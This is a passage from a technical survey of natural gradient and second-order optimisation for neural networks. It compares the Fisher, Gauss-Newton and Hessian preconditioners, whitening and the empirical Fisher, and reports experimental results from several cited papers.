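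*True Asymptotic Natural Gradient Optimization* (Ollivier, 2017) presents an algorithm that follows the natural gradient in the limit of small learning rates, without explicitly estimating the Fisher matrix. On quadratic models the algorithm is a form of averaged SGD, which connects the two methods directly. Models with many parameters need small learning rates for the approximation to be good.

With averaging, the natural gradient is therefore no longer uniquely efficient, but the choice of B still changes how much the starting point affects the error. The starting error contributes H⁻¹B e₀/(αk) to ē, which reduces to e₀/(αk) when B = H. When B is the identity, H⁻¹ magnifies the starting error in directions of low curvature, and the largest stable α is too small to compensate.

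The two-parameter model shows how much this can matter. The table gives its expected excess loss in nats. Averaged SGD uses a constant step size of 1/9.22, as in the earlier example.

| Observations | Natural gradient, step size 1/k | Averaged SGD, starting at (1, −1) | Averaged SGD, starting at (10, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00029 | 0.023 |
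| 100,000 | 0.000010 | 0.000013 | 0.00040 |

The natural gradient's results do not depend on the starting point, because its first step removes the starting error. From the nearer starting point, averaged SGD's excess loss is never much larger than the natural gradient's, and the two are almost equal after 100,000 observations. From the farther starting point, averaged SGD's excess loss is still about 40 times the natural gradient's after the same number of observations.

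Martens argues that the error from the starting point often matters more in practice than the asymptotic rate, because training usually stops long before the noise term dominates. Large batches reduce the noise, which strengthens his argument. But averaged SGD usually works much better when the average gradually discounts early estimates, although its variance then never quite reaches zero. Any advantage the natural gradient keeps over averaged SGD is in speed, because it comes from removing the starting error in fewer steps.

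### Repeated passes over fixed data

The efficiency theorem assumes that every observation is new, so the learner has no training set to overfit. Neural network training often makes many passes over a fixed dataset, sometimes with more parameters than examples. Many parameter vectors may then fit the training data perfectly, and the choice of optimiser affects which of them training finds. The Cramér–Rao bound does not determine how well that solution generalises to new data.

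Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, study this question for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Training starts with all parameters at zero and continues until the model fits every label. Gradient descent ends at the solution whose parameter vector has the smallest Euclidean length, while natural gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest θᵀFθ, which in this model is the average squared output on new inputs.

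This difference explains why the natural gradient copes better with noisy labels. In linear regression, the final solution is the sum of a fit to the true signal and a fit to the noise. The fit to the noise is pure error, and its contribution to the squared prediction error is its own value of θᵀFθ. The natural gradient makes this as small as possible for a model that fits every label. In the limit of large datasets, Amari and colleagues show that the error due to noise is at least

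σ²/(γ − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and γ > 1 is the number of parameters per example. Natural gradient descent attains this minimum. An incorrect model can have a similar effect to label noise, because the part of the target that the model cannot represent looks random to it.

Which preconditioner fits the signal with the lowest error depends on the target, which is unknown. Gradient descent has the lower error if the true parameters are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient descent has the lower error if they are concentrated in directions where the inputs vary least.

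These advantages depend on computing the Fisher matrix F over the population of inputs. If F is computed from the training inputs alone, natural gradient descent reaches the same solution as gradient descent, whether it uses the pseudo-inverse of F or adds damping. The better generalisation therefore requires information about the input distribution beyond what the training set contains, which could come from a large collection of unlabelled examples.

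Gradient descent may also do better with early stopping, even if natural gradient descent would have lower error at the end of training, because the error due to noise grows throughout training under every preconditioner the analysis covers. A compromise between the two methods can do better than either. Amari and colleagues analyse the preconditioner F + αI in kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features. With a suitable α, it reaches the best possible rate of error in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples, while gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to a power of the number of examples.

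Amari and colleagues also tested these predictions on neural networks, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each small two-layer "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network until the student's training error was below 0.2% of its initial value. They estimated F from as many as 100,000 unlabelled images.

In the label-noise experiment, which used 1,024 training examples, the noise hurt both methods but hurt gradient descent more. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was a larger network, trained enough that the student found it hard to imitate. When F was estimated from fewer unlabelled images, the results of natural gradient descent moved closer to those of gradient descent, as the theory predicts. The experiments support the linear analysis, but they cover small students trained on squared error, and the paper does not prove that the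 analysis extends to neural networks.

### Information that whitening removes

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, reach a more negative conclusion. Their main theorem covers any model whose first layer is fully connected and starts with random weights that favour no direction. If X is the matrix of training inputs, with one column per example, gradient descent can use those inputs only through

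K = XᵀX,

the table of inner products between examples. The first layer multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix W, and each gradient step changes the result WX by a matrix times K. Nothing in training distinguishes the dataset from a rotated copy of it, which has the same K.

Whitening the inputs removes information from K. When there are no more examples than input features, whitening turns K into the identity matrix, so all training examples become perpendicular and equally long. Two images of cats are then no more similar to each other than either is to an image of a truck. If the whitening transform also uses the test inputs, predictions on them carry no information about the correct labels. If it uses only the training inputs, the model can still generalise to some extent by interpolating between training examples.

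Whitening removes a smaller share of the usable information in the inputs as the dataset grows. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything in the inputs that can affect the model's predictions. For N examples with d features each, where N is well above d, the count is about Nd − d²/2 before whitening and at most Nd − d² after it. Whitening therefore removes at least a third of these numbers when N = 2d, and about 5% when N = 10d.

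Linear regression with squared error provides the connection to the natural gradient, because its Hessian and Fisher matrix are both proportional to XXᵀ. In this setting, Newton's method on the original inputs makes the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened inputs. Very wide neural networks behave like linear models in their parameters, so the result extends to them, with the number of parameters in place of d. Second-order methods could therefore lose information even on large datasets.

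Wadia and colleagues also describe how the harm arises. Gradient descent on a linear model first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions carry the signal and the rest carry mostly noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening makes the model learn all directions at the same rate, so no stopping time separates the signal from the noise.

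This explanation fits the finding of Amari and colleagues that, in linear regression with more parameters than examples, natural gradient descent using the Fisher matrix of the training inputs reaches the same final solution as gradient descent. Any harm there must come from the path to the solution and from stopping before the end. The most extreme result, complete failure to generalise, requires including test inputs when computing the whitening transform, which an optimiser using only training data cannot do.

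Wadia and colleagues found that whitening also did substantial harm under less extreme conditions. On CIFAR-10, linear models and fully connected networks did worse on whitened inputs. For the fully connected networks, a 20% gap remained at the largest dataset size, which had about ten times as many examples as features. The theory predicts little effect when examples greatly outnumber features. Whitening also hurt a convolutional network that does not meet the theorem's conditions.

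Wadia and colleagues also tested second-order optimisation directly by training a small convolutional network on unwhitened images with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, which here equals the Fisher matrix. The network reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth of the steps gradient descent needed. At that point, its training loss was lower than with gradient descent, but its test loss was higher.

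Damping removed much of this trade-off. The damped method, tested on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, replaced the Gauss-Newton matrix G with (1 − λ)G + λI, where λ = 0 gives the undamped method and λ = 1 gives gradient descent. Every value of λ below 1 reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent, and at about λ = 0.5 the test loss was also lower. At that setting, the method acts like Gauss-Newton in directions with curvature above 1 and like gradient descent in the rest. It therefore learns the dominant directions at equal rates but still learns the weakest ones slowly.

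## Faster optimisation and the curvature of the loss

Averaged SGD is as accurate as the natural gradient in the long run, so the natural gradient's remaining advantage is that it can remove the starting error in far fewer steps. The size of this advantage depends on how the loss curves and how well the Fisher matrix captures that curvature.

### Why gradient descent slows down

Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, with curvature H. Leaving gradient noise aside, a gradient descent step changes the error e in the parameters to

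e ← (I − ηH)e.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The most sharply curved direction limits the step size, because the error there grows once η exceeds 2/λ_max. In the flattest direction ηλ is then tiny, and the error hardly shrinks. The best fixed compromise is η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min), which reduces the error in both directions by the factor

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

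per step, where κ is the condition number. When κ is large, cutting the error tenfold takes about 1.15κ steps.

In the two-parameter example κ is about 6,900, so plain gradient descent takes about 7,900 steps to cut the error tenfold. Momentum with well-chosen settings would reduce this to roughly 100 steps, while a single natural gradient step removes the error entirely.

The "best" step size is best only for the worst-case error in the parameters. With it, the error along the sensitive direction changes sign at every step and barely shrinks, so the loss takes about 14,500 steps to fall to the level that a step size of 1/9.22, about half as large, reaches in one step.

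With a preconditioner B, each step changes the error e to (I − ηB⁻¹H)e, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of B⁻¹H replaces κ. The natural gradient uses B = F, so it converges faster near a minimum the more closely F resembles H, though a rough resemblance is enough for fast convergence. For example, if H is between half and twice F in every direction, the ratio is at most four, and five steps cut the error, measured by F, tenfold.

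### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

Martens builds an explanation of the natural gradient on this fact. Every preconditioned method with η = 1 minimises a quadratic model of the loss,

M(d) = L(θ) + ∇Lᵀd + ½ dᵀBd.

On this account, the natural gradient makes more progress than gradient descent because F is a more accurate and less conservative model of the loss's curvature than a multiple of the identity.

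The most accurate quadratic model uses H itself, which gives Newton's method. But H can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum, and Newton's method may then raise the loss. Take again the model that predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m = e^γ, when the true mean is 2. Let training start at γ = −1, where m ≈ 0.37. The expected loss is ½(m − 2)² up to a constant, and its gradient with respect to γ is m(m − 2) ≈ −0.60, so γ should rise. The second derivative is

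H = m² + m(m − 2) ≈ 0.14 − 0.60 = −0.47.

Newton's step divides by this negative number and lowers γ to −2.29, which takes m down to 0.10.

The two terms in H have different origins. For a general model with outputs z, the chain rule gives

H = E_data[JᵀSJ] + E_data[Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ].

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which would be the full curvature of the loss if the model were linear. The second is the curvature of the model's outputs, weighted by the slope of the loss. If the loss is convex in the outputs, S has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does G. In the example, G = m² ≈ 0.14, and the Gauss-Newton step correctly raises γ.

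Nouy and Somacal attribute the second term to curvature in the set of functions that the model can represent, but the parameterisation also contributes. In the example, the set of available means is the positive half-line, which has no curvature, so the second term comes entirely from the choice m = e^γ.

The second term also remains in networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single active unit followed by an output weight computes w₂w₁x, which has a non-zero mixed second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂. Martens suggests that G and H coincide for such networks because each unit is piecewise linear, but this is true only if one layer's weights vary at a time.

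### When the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix

The gradient of the log-loss on one example is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the outputs. Taking outer products and averaging over the model's distribution gives

F = E_data[Jᵀ F_z J],

where F_z is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to z. G has the same form with S in place of F_z. The information identity, applied to the outputs, gives F_z = E_model[S]. This explains the condition stated earlier, that the two matrices agree whenever S does not depend on the outcome y.

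Exponential families with natural parameters z meet this condition because their log-loss has the form

ℓ = log Z(z) − zᵀT(y),

where Z normalises the distribution and T(y) is some function of the outcome. Only the first part is curved in z, and it does not contain y. For squared error S is the identity. For a classifier whose outputs are logits (the unnormalised scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities p), the loss is cross-entropy and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

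The result depends on which computations count as part of the model and which as part of the loss. If the softmax counts as part of the model, the outputs are the probabilities. The second derivatives of the loss −log p_y with respect to these outputs depend on the observed label and equal the outer product of its first derivatives. G therefore becomes the empirical Fisher, although the network and its predictions are unchanged. Martens follows Nicol Schraudolph's advice to put as much of the computation as possible into the loss while keeping the loss convex. This keeps G closer to the Hessian because the approximation linearises less of the computation.

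F is also usable in some cases where G is not. If a network predicts the mean and log-variance of a Gaussian, S has a negative eigenvalue whenever the outcome differs from the predicted mean. Averaging S over the model's own distribution removes the negative eigenvalue and gives a diagonal matrix, with entries of one over the variance for the mean and ½ for the log-variance.

### Damping

Even with a positive curvature matrix, the full step can be much too long. In the example, the Gauss-Newton step raises γ from −1 to 3.44, where the quadratic model predicts a loss of zero. But the actual mean there is about 31, and the loss rises from 1.33 to 423.

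Damping with ε = 0.22 adds 0.22 to G and takes the mean to 1.99 instead. Each value of ε corresponds to a radius around the current parameters, and the damped step goes to the lowest point of the undamped quadratic model within that radius. Optimisation researchers call the region within the radius a trust region.

The quadratic model is more accurate in some regions than in others, so the right radius changes during training, and Martens therefore argues against any fixed ε. The Levenberg–Marquardt method adjusts ε by comparing the predicted fall in the loss with the actual fall. It raises ε if the loss fell much less than predicted and lowers ε if the prediction was accurate.

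### Why the approximation beats the original

For neural networks, the Hessian H generally does not work better than F, although it should if F works because it approximates H. Martens cites several studies, beginning with Schraudolph's in 2002, in which G performed much better than H, and concedes that the local convergence theory cannot explain this. That theory treats the loss as exactly quadratic, in which case no matrix can do better than H.

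Martens offers some possible reasons but labels them as speculation. Negative curvature cannot continue far in any direction, because the loss is convex in the outputs and bounded below. In H, negative curvature from one example can cancel positive curvature from another, which makes H harder to estimate from a small batch. The curvature of the network's outputs may also change sign frequently as the parameters move, so even an accurate measurement at one point would be a poor guide to the curvature over the rest of the step.

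In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) argue instead that Gauss-Newton should not count as an approximation to Newton's method. Their explanation concerns how the prediction errors evolve.

Stack the model's outputs on all training examples into one vector, and let r be the difference between this vector and the targets. Let J now hold the derivatives of all these outputs. With squared error, the gradient with respect to θ is Jᵀr, up to a constant factor. If the steps are infinitesimal and τ measures training time, gradient descent changes θ at the rate −Jᵀr. The outputs change at J times that rate, so

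dr/dτ = −JJᵀr.

The eigenvalues of JJᵀ determine how fast each component of the error decays, and they depend on the choice of parameterisation.

Gauss-Newton changes θ at the rate −(JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀr, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The errors then follow

dr/dτ = −J(JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀr = −JJ⁺r.

The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ shows the difference. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the positive singular values. Substituting gives

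JJᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, but JJ⁺ = UUᵀ.

The singular values cancel, leaving a projection onto the output changes that the parameters can produce. That set of changes is the same in every smooth, invertible parameterisation. If the parameters can change all the outputs independently, the projection is the identity, and

r(τ) = e^(−τ) r(0).

Every component of the error decays at the same rate. Best McKay and colleagues call this error whitening.

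Newton's method behaves differently even with infinitesimal steps. It changes θ at the rate −H⁻¹∇L, so the gradient changes at the rate −∇L. The gradient of the loss therefore decays exponentially, rather than the error in the predictions. In the one-parameter example, the gradient m(m − 2) is zero at the correct mean of 2, but it also approaches zero as m falls towards 0, and Newton's method moves m towards 0 when it starts from 0.37. A common fix is to set the negative eigenvalues of H to zero and skip the corresponding directions, but in this example that would leave the model where it started, because there is only one parameter.

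For losses other than squared error, Best McKay and colleagues distinguish two methods. The first uses the full Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀSJ. It takes the Newton step for the outputs, −S⁻¹ times the slope of the loss, and projects it onto the output changes that the parameters can produce. Martens had derived essentially the same description of the natural gradient. The second method, a Jacobian-only version, uses JᵀJ whatever the loss, so it projects the plain slope instead.

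Both versions remove the singular values of J, but their errors can decay at very different rates. If the loss is ¼r⁴ and the projection is the identity, the full version gives dr/dτ = −r/3 and the Jacobian-only version gives dr/dτ = −r³. An error of 0.1 then halves in about 2 units of training time with the full version and 150 with the Jacobian-only version. With cross-entropy, where the error is p − y for a label vector y, the full version again produces uniform exponential decay. The Jacobian-only version slows down as the predictions approach the labels, because S shrinks towards zero.

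### Comparisons with Newton, Adam and Muon

Best McKay and colleagues compared both versions with Newton's method, Adam, and Muon, a recent optimiser that preconditions each weight matrix separately. One task was to fit a sum of two sine patterns on a square with a 12,951-parameter network, using either the quartic loss above or the log-cosh loss, which resembles squared error when errors are small. Another was to classify MNIST handwritten digits using cross-entropy loss.

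| Method | Squared error after training with quartic loss | Squared error after training with log-cosh loss | MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 84.9% |
| Jacobian-only Gauss-Newton | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 98.1% |
| Newton | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% |
| Muon | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.4% |
| Adam | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.7% |

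The regression results fit the theory closely. The full version reached errors at least 10,000 times smaller than Newton, Muon and Adam did, and it took 7,001 steps while Muon and Adam took 200,001. The Jacobian-only version matched the full version on the log-cosh loss and stalled on the quartic loss, as the decay rates predict.

On MNIST, the full Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix, so the method that came last was a natural gradient method. Its accuracy rose to about 90% in roughly ten steps and then fell. Best McKay and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalues of S, which approach zero as the classifier becomes confident and make inverting S numerically unstable. Their implementation discards eigenvalues below a tiny cutoff and searches for a good step size, but they describe no damping. The failure may therefore be due more to the lack of damping than to the matrix itself.

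The margin over Adam and Muon is less certain than the margin over Newton. The paper lists only one initial learning rate for Adam and Muon, while the matrix-based methods used a step size chosen at every iteration. The comparison with Newton used the same settings for both methods, although "Newton" here means the version with negative eigenvalues set to zero.

Best McKay and colleagues also trained a 3,021-parameter network to solve the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard test problem for networks that learn solutions of differential equations. Gauss-Newton reached a relative error of 0.0001, and Adam reached 0.4. Even with twice as many steps as Gauss-Newton, Newton's method had an error of 0.99, about as bad as predicting zero everywhere. In a control problem where the network supplied its own training targets, only Gauss-Newton recovered the characteristic shape of the known solution.

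### Convergence in wide networks

Infinitesimal steps and a projection equal to the identity are strong assumptions. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a version of the same result for steps of ordinary size. They consider squared error and a network with one output, and use the pseudo-inverse of F. Their theorem has two conditions:

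- At the start of training, the rows of J are linearly independent, so the parameters can change the output on every example independently. This requires at least as many parameters as examples.
- J stays nearly constant near the starting point. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at the start, J may change by at most (C/3)√λ, for some C < ½, within a distance 3‖r(0)‖/√λ of the initial parameters.

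The first condition makes the projection the identity. The second keeps the network close to its linear approximation, so a finite step changes the outputs almost as intended. If the step size η is at most (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², then after k steps

‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − η)^k ‖r(0)‖².

This is linear convergence, meaning that the error falls by at least a constant factor at every step. With C = 0.1, η can be as large as 0.66, and at that value three steps cut the squared error at least tenfold. Unlike the rate of gradient descent, this rate does not depend on the condition number of JJᵀ.

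Zhang and colleagues show that both conditions hold with high probability for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random initial weights and a fixed output layer. The inputs must have unit length, and no two may be parallel. For N training examples, earlier bounds for gradient descent on such networks allow step sizes of order 1/N, whereas the natural gradient allows a step size that doesn't depend on N. But the required width includes a factor of N⁴, which is a trillion for 1,000 examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks used in practice.

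An experiment in the paper suggests that the behaviour appears at much smaller widths. In a network with two hidden layers of 6,000 units each, applied to two classes of MNIST, a natural gradient step changed the outputs almost exactly as gradient descent on the outputs would. The match was worse with 100 units per layer.

The paper also covers K-FAC, which approximates F by a product of small matrices for each layer. K-FAC also converges linearly on a sufficiently wide network of the same kind, but its guaranteed rate depends on the condition number of the input matrix. For losses other than squared error, Zhang and colleagues prove that the method converges linearly with the Jacobian-only matrix, at a rate that worsens with the condition number of the loss's own curvature. They expected the Fisher matrix to remove this dependence. The quartic regression experiment seven years later supports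 the idea behind that expectation, though the theorem does not cover the quartic loss because that loss has zero curvature at zero error.

### Amari's claim about plateaus

Zhang and colleagues note that Amari's original argument for speed assumed that a convex quadratic approximates the loss well. In the 1998 paper, Amari also suggested, more tentatively, that the natural gradient might eliminate plateaus or make them less serious. Plateaus are long stretches of training in which the loss of a multilayer network barely falls.

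In a model with mean ab and a target of 1, gradient descent begins very slowly if a and b both start at 0.01, because the gradient is close to zero. The natural gradient compensates by dividing by F, whose entries are also small, so with infinitesimal steps the error decays at the usual rate from the start. However, a full step with η = 1 sends a and b to about 50 and their product to about 2,500. At a = b = 0, the gradient and F are both exactly zero, so the natural gradient provides no direction in which to leave that point. In practice, escaping plateaus therefore depends on damping, which also slows the escape.

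### Full Gauss-Newton on language models

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much an almost exact Gauss-Newton step could speed up the training of transformer language models. They trained models of 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text. G is too large to store for models of this size, so at each step they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. They used Muon to minimise the approximate loss, then searched for the best step length along the direction it produced.

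The main experiment measured the number of steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25, using batches so large that increasing them further would hardly reduce that number. Full Gauss-Newton took 54 steps. SOAP, which preconditions each layer separately, took 292, 5.4 times as many, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. (The abstract reports a 5.4-fold gain over both, but the detailed results support that figure only for SOAP.) A layerwise version of Gauss-Newton, which ignores the curvature between layers, took 78 steps.

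The advantage depended on batch size. When Abreu and colleagues trained the larger model on a fixed 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW, a common variant of Adam, stayed above 4.4. This is consistent with Martens's analysis of noisy quadratics, in which using curvature removes the starting error faster but, with averaging, does not reduce the error due to noise.

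Taking fewer steps did not reduce the amount of computation. Each of the 54 steps processed 240 million tokens, which the inner optimiser, Muon, worked through in batches of about 131,000. Each step therefore contained roughly 1,800 Muon steps on the approximate problem. Abreu and colleagues treat Muon applied directly to the real network, with that same small batch size, as an upper limit on what their method can achieve.

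The paper describes its Gauss-Newton implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the hardware times in the appendix show a larger gap. For the fixed-data runs at 150 million parameters, the standard optimisers needed 6 to 20 hours on one processor, and Gauss-Newton needed one to three days on four. The experiment establishes how few sequential updates are possible when data can be processed in parallel, and the paper presents this as a target for methods that need less computation.

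### Curvature or parameterisation

With squared error, JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The first matrix is the Gauss-Newton curvature, up to a constant, and the second describes how the parameterisation distorts the decay of errors. The same condition number therefore slows gradient descent under either explanation. In the two-parameter example, where H = G as well, no experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Evidence for one over the other has to come from models that are nonlinear in their parameters, or from losses other than squared error.

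Newton's method trained poorly in regression and on the Allen–Cahn equation, even though it accounts for the curvature more completely. This is evidence against the simplest curvature explanation, but it does not rule out Martens's suggestion that the model's curvature is accurate at a point but misleading over the length of a step. If that were the whole problem, Newton's method should lose its disadvantage when the steps are very small, whereas the error-whitening explanation predicts that the disadvantage would remain.

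Best McKay and colleagues did not run that test, but they compared directions at single points, where step length has no effect. On the quartic task, they followed the path that Muon took and computed how each method would change the outputs. The cosine similarity between the Newton and Gauss-Newton changes (1 means identical directions) was 0.31 at a loss of about 0.01 and 0.90 at a loss of about 0.00001. Along Newton's path, it was 0.24 and 0.65 at similar losses. The dropped term thus changes the direction itself, and Newton's method tends to stay in regions where that term is large.

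Removing the effect of the parameterisation is not enough to explain the speed either. Both Gauss-Newton versions do this, but on the quartic loss the one that also used the loss's curvature ended with an error about 90,000 times smaller. On MNIST, using the loss's curvature made the results worse. The natural gradient therefore seems to gain speed by cancelling J and, if S is safe to invert, by using the curvature of the loss. Using the model's own curvature, which F leaves out, has mostly hindered optimisation, although on MNIST Newton's method beat the undamped Gauss-Newton step.

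The language-model experiments provide less evidence on this question, because Abreu and colleagues did not include the full Hessian. They also tried keeping the exact loss on the linearised network instead of a quadratic approximation, and this made little difference. Any benefit from the loss's curvature therefore seems to require only its second derivatives.

The layerwise result also suggests that exact error whitening is unnecessary. With squared error, a separate Gauss-Newton step for each layer projects the error onto the changes that layer can produce. Applying all the steps together adds these projections, and the sum is generally not a projection. In the extreme case where every layer could correct all the errors alone, the sum would be the identity multiplied by the number of layers, so the combined step would have exactly the right direction but be far too long. This may be why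 the layerwise method needed a search over step sizes down to about 0.04, while a minimum of 0.25 was enough for the full method.

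## Whitened parameters, whitened gradients and the empirical Fisher

Natural gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent in whitened coordinates, where a step of a given length changes the predictions by the same amount whatever its direction. Researchers also describe Adam and its relatives as whitening methods, but they whiten the gradient instead of the parameters, which produces a different step. These optimisers also estimate their matrix from observed outcomes, so it is closer to the empirical Fisher than to F.

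### Whitening a signal

Let x be a random vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. To whiten x is to multiply it by a matrix W that makes the covariance of the result the identity:

WΣWᵀ = I.

Each component of Wx has variance 1, and no two components are correlated. One whitening matrix is W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric positive-definite matrix whose square is Σ. There are infinitely many others, because if Q is a rotation (QQᵀ = I), then QW also whitens x. A cloud of points that spreads equally in all directions still does after rotation.

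### Whitening the parameters

Sohl-Dickstein applies this idea to the parameters of a model, treating the metric F as an inverse covariance. A small step dθ has squared length dθᵀF dθ under this metric. In the new parameters φ = F^(1/2)θ, this is the ordinary squared length dφᵀdφ.

An efficient estimate of θ from k observations attains the Cramér–Rao bound, so its error covariance is F⁻¹/k. Multiplying the error by F^(1/2) changes its covariance to I/k, so the data determine every direction in the new parameters φ equally well.

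Gradient descent in φ involves two conversions. Let g be the gradient that the optimiser uses, from one example or a batch. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to φ is F^(−1/2)g, so φ changes by −ηF^(−1/2)g. Converting this change back to θ requires a second multiplication by F^(−1/2), which gives

−ηF^(−1/2)F^(−1/2)g = −ηF⁻¹g.

This is the natural gradient step, and rotating the whitening matrix doesn't change it. If φ = QF^(1/2)θ, where Q is a rotation, the gradient becomes QF^(−1/2)g. Converting back to θ multiplies this by F^(−1/2)Qᵀ, so Q cancels.

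For most models F changes with θ, and no single choice of φ is white everywhere. Sohl-Dickstein therefore holds F fixed for one or more steps and then recomputes it. While F is fixed, any other gradient-based optimiser can run on φ.

Whitening the inputs to each layer of a network achieves part of this with much less computation. In *Natural Neural Networks* (2015), Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues consider the block of F for one layer's weights. Let h be the layer's inputs and δ the gradient with respect to its outputs before the nonlinearity. If h and δ are independent, the block is the Kronecker product of E[δδᵀ] and E[hhᵀ], so each of its entries is an entry of one times an entry of the other. Their method, PRONG, inserts a matrix U that whitens h and trains the weights V that come after it. A gradient step on V changes the combined weights VU by the ordinary gradient times UᵀU, which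 is the inverse of E[hhᵀ]. PRONG therefore applies the full inverse of one factor and leaves out the other. On a small network trained on shrunken MNIST images, this reduced the condition number of the Fisher matrix by more than 95%. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) shows that an idealised PRONG, which whitens again after every update, is equivalent to an approximate natural gradient method. Batch normalisation resembles a diagonal version of PRONG, since it rescales each unit's activations to unit variance over a batch but leaves the correlations between units.

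### Whitening the gradient

The other kind of whitening treats the gradient as the signal. If C is the covariance of g, the vector C^(−1/2)g has covariance I, and the optimiser uses this vector directly as its step:

θ ← θ − ηC^(−1/2)g.

When C = F, this vector is the gradient with respect to φ from the previous calculation. Natural gradient descent converts it back to the original parameters, whereas gradient whitening applies it directly to θ.

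Without the second conversion, a rotation Q no longer cancels. QC^(−1/2)g is as white as C^(−1/2)g but points in a different direction, so whiteness alone does not determine the step. In two dimensions, a half-turn reverses the step and increases the loss. Optimisers that whiten the full gradient usually choose the symmetric root, which keeps the whitened gradient as close as possible to the original in mean square.

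Omitting the conversion hurts convergence in the two-parameter example. With C = F, the whitened gradient at the starting point (1, −1) is about (2.68, 0.25), so b still moves away from its optimum, as it does in gradient descent. Near the optimum, the speed of convergence depends on the condition number of F^(−1/2)F = F^(1/2), which is the square root of the condition number of F.

The table compares the three steps. Its last column shows, for the earlier regression on time, how many times further one step moves the predictions if the input is in seconds instead of minutes.

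| Step | Condition number | Steps to cut the parameter error tenfold | Effect of changing minutes to seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, g | about 6,900 | about 7,900 | 3,600 times |
| Whitened gradient, F^(−1/2)g | 83 | about 96 | 60 times |
| Natural gradient, F⁻¹g | 1 | 1 | no change |

The figure of 60 arises because the change of units multiplies both the gradient and its standard deviation by 60. The whitened step in the weight therefore stays the same, but each unit of weight now has 60 times the effect on the predictions.

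The square root makes the step independent of the scale of the loss, as Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?*. Summing the loss over a batch instead of averaging it multiplies g by the batch size and C by the square of the batch size. The two factors cancel in C^(−1/2)g but not in C⁻¹g. However, the square root loses the invariance under linear changes of parameters that the full inverse provides.

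### The empirical Fisher as a curvature matrix

The empirical Fisher uses gradients that training already produces, so according to Martens it requires essentially no extra computation. The original Adam paper describes Adam's running average of squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

Martens gives a one-parameter example in which the substitution fails. The model predicts a Gaussian with mean t and variance 1, and the only observation is 0. Up to a constant, the loss is ½t², with gradient t. The Fisher matrix is 1, but the empirical Fisher is t². Dividing the gradient by each gives

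t ← t − ηt (Fisher), t ← t − η/t (empirical Fisher).

The first rule converges for any η between 0 and 2, and reaches the optimum in one step if η = 1. Under the second rule, steps get longer as t approaches the optimum. With η = 0.1, a step from t = 10 has length 0.01, while a step from t = 0.1 has length 1 and overshoots to −0.9.

Taking the square root of the empirical Fisher gives every step the same length, η. The parameter then comes within η of the optimum and jumps back and forth across it. Martens finds that, for powers of the empirical Fisher from ½ to 1, the rule converges only if the power is below 1 and the step size shrinks to zero fast enough. Even then, the error falls only about as fast as the step size.

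This example has no gradient noise, and noise would also prevent the true Fisher matrix from giving such fast convergence. Martens answers that a good stochastic method should recover nearly optimal behaviour when the noise is small, as it is in practice with large batches.

Including past gradients in the preconditioner makes the problem less severe, as Martens notes of AdaGrad. Suppose the rule divides by the sum of the squared gradients so far. This sum never falls below the first squared gradient, so the steps cannot explode near the optimum. From t = 1 with η = 0.5, the parameter moves to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.19, and continues to converge. But the right step size now depends on the starting point. From t = 10 with the same η, the sum starts at 100 and keeps growing, and t is still above 9 after a million steps.

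Kunstner and colleagues examine the arguments for the empirical Fisher more generally. One argument is that it is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix when probabilities count as the model's outputs, as in the earlier softmax example. For squared error with a single output f and prediction error r, the two matrices are

F = E_data[∇f ∇fᵀ], empirical Fisher = E_data[r² ∇f ∇fᵀ].

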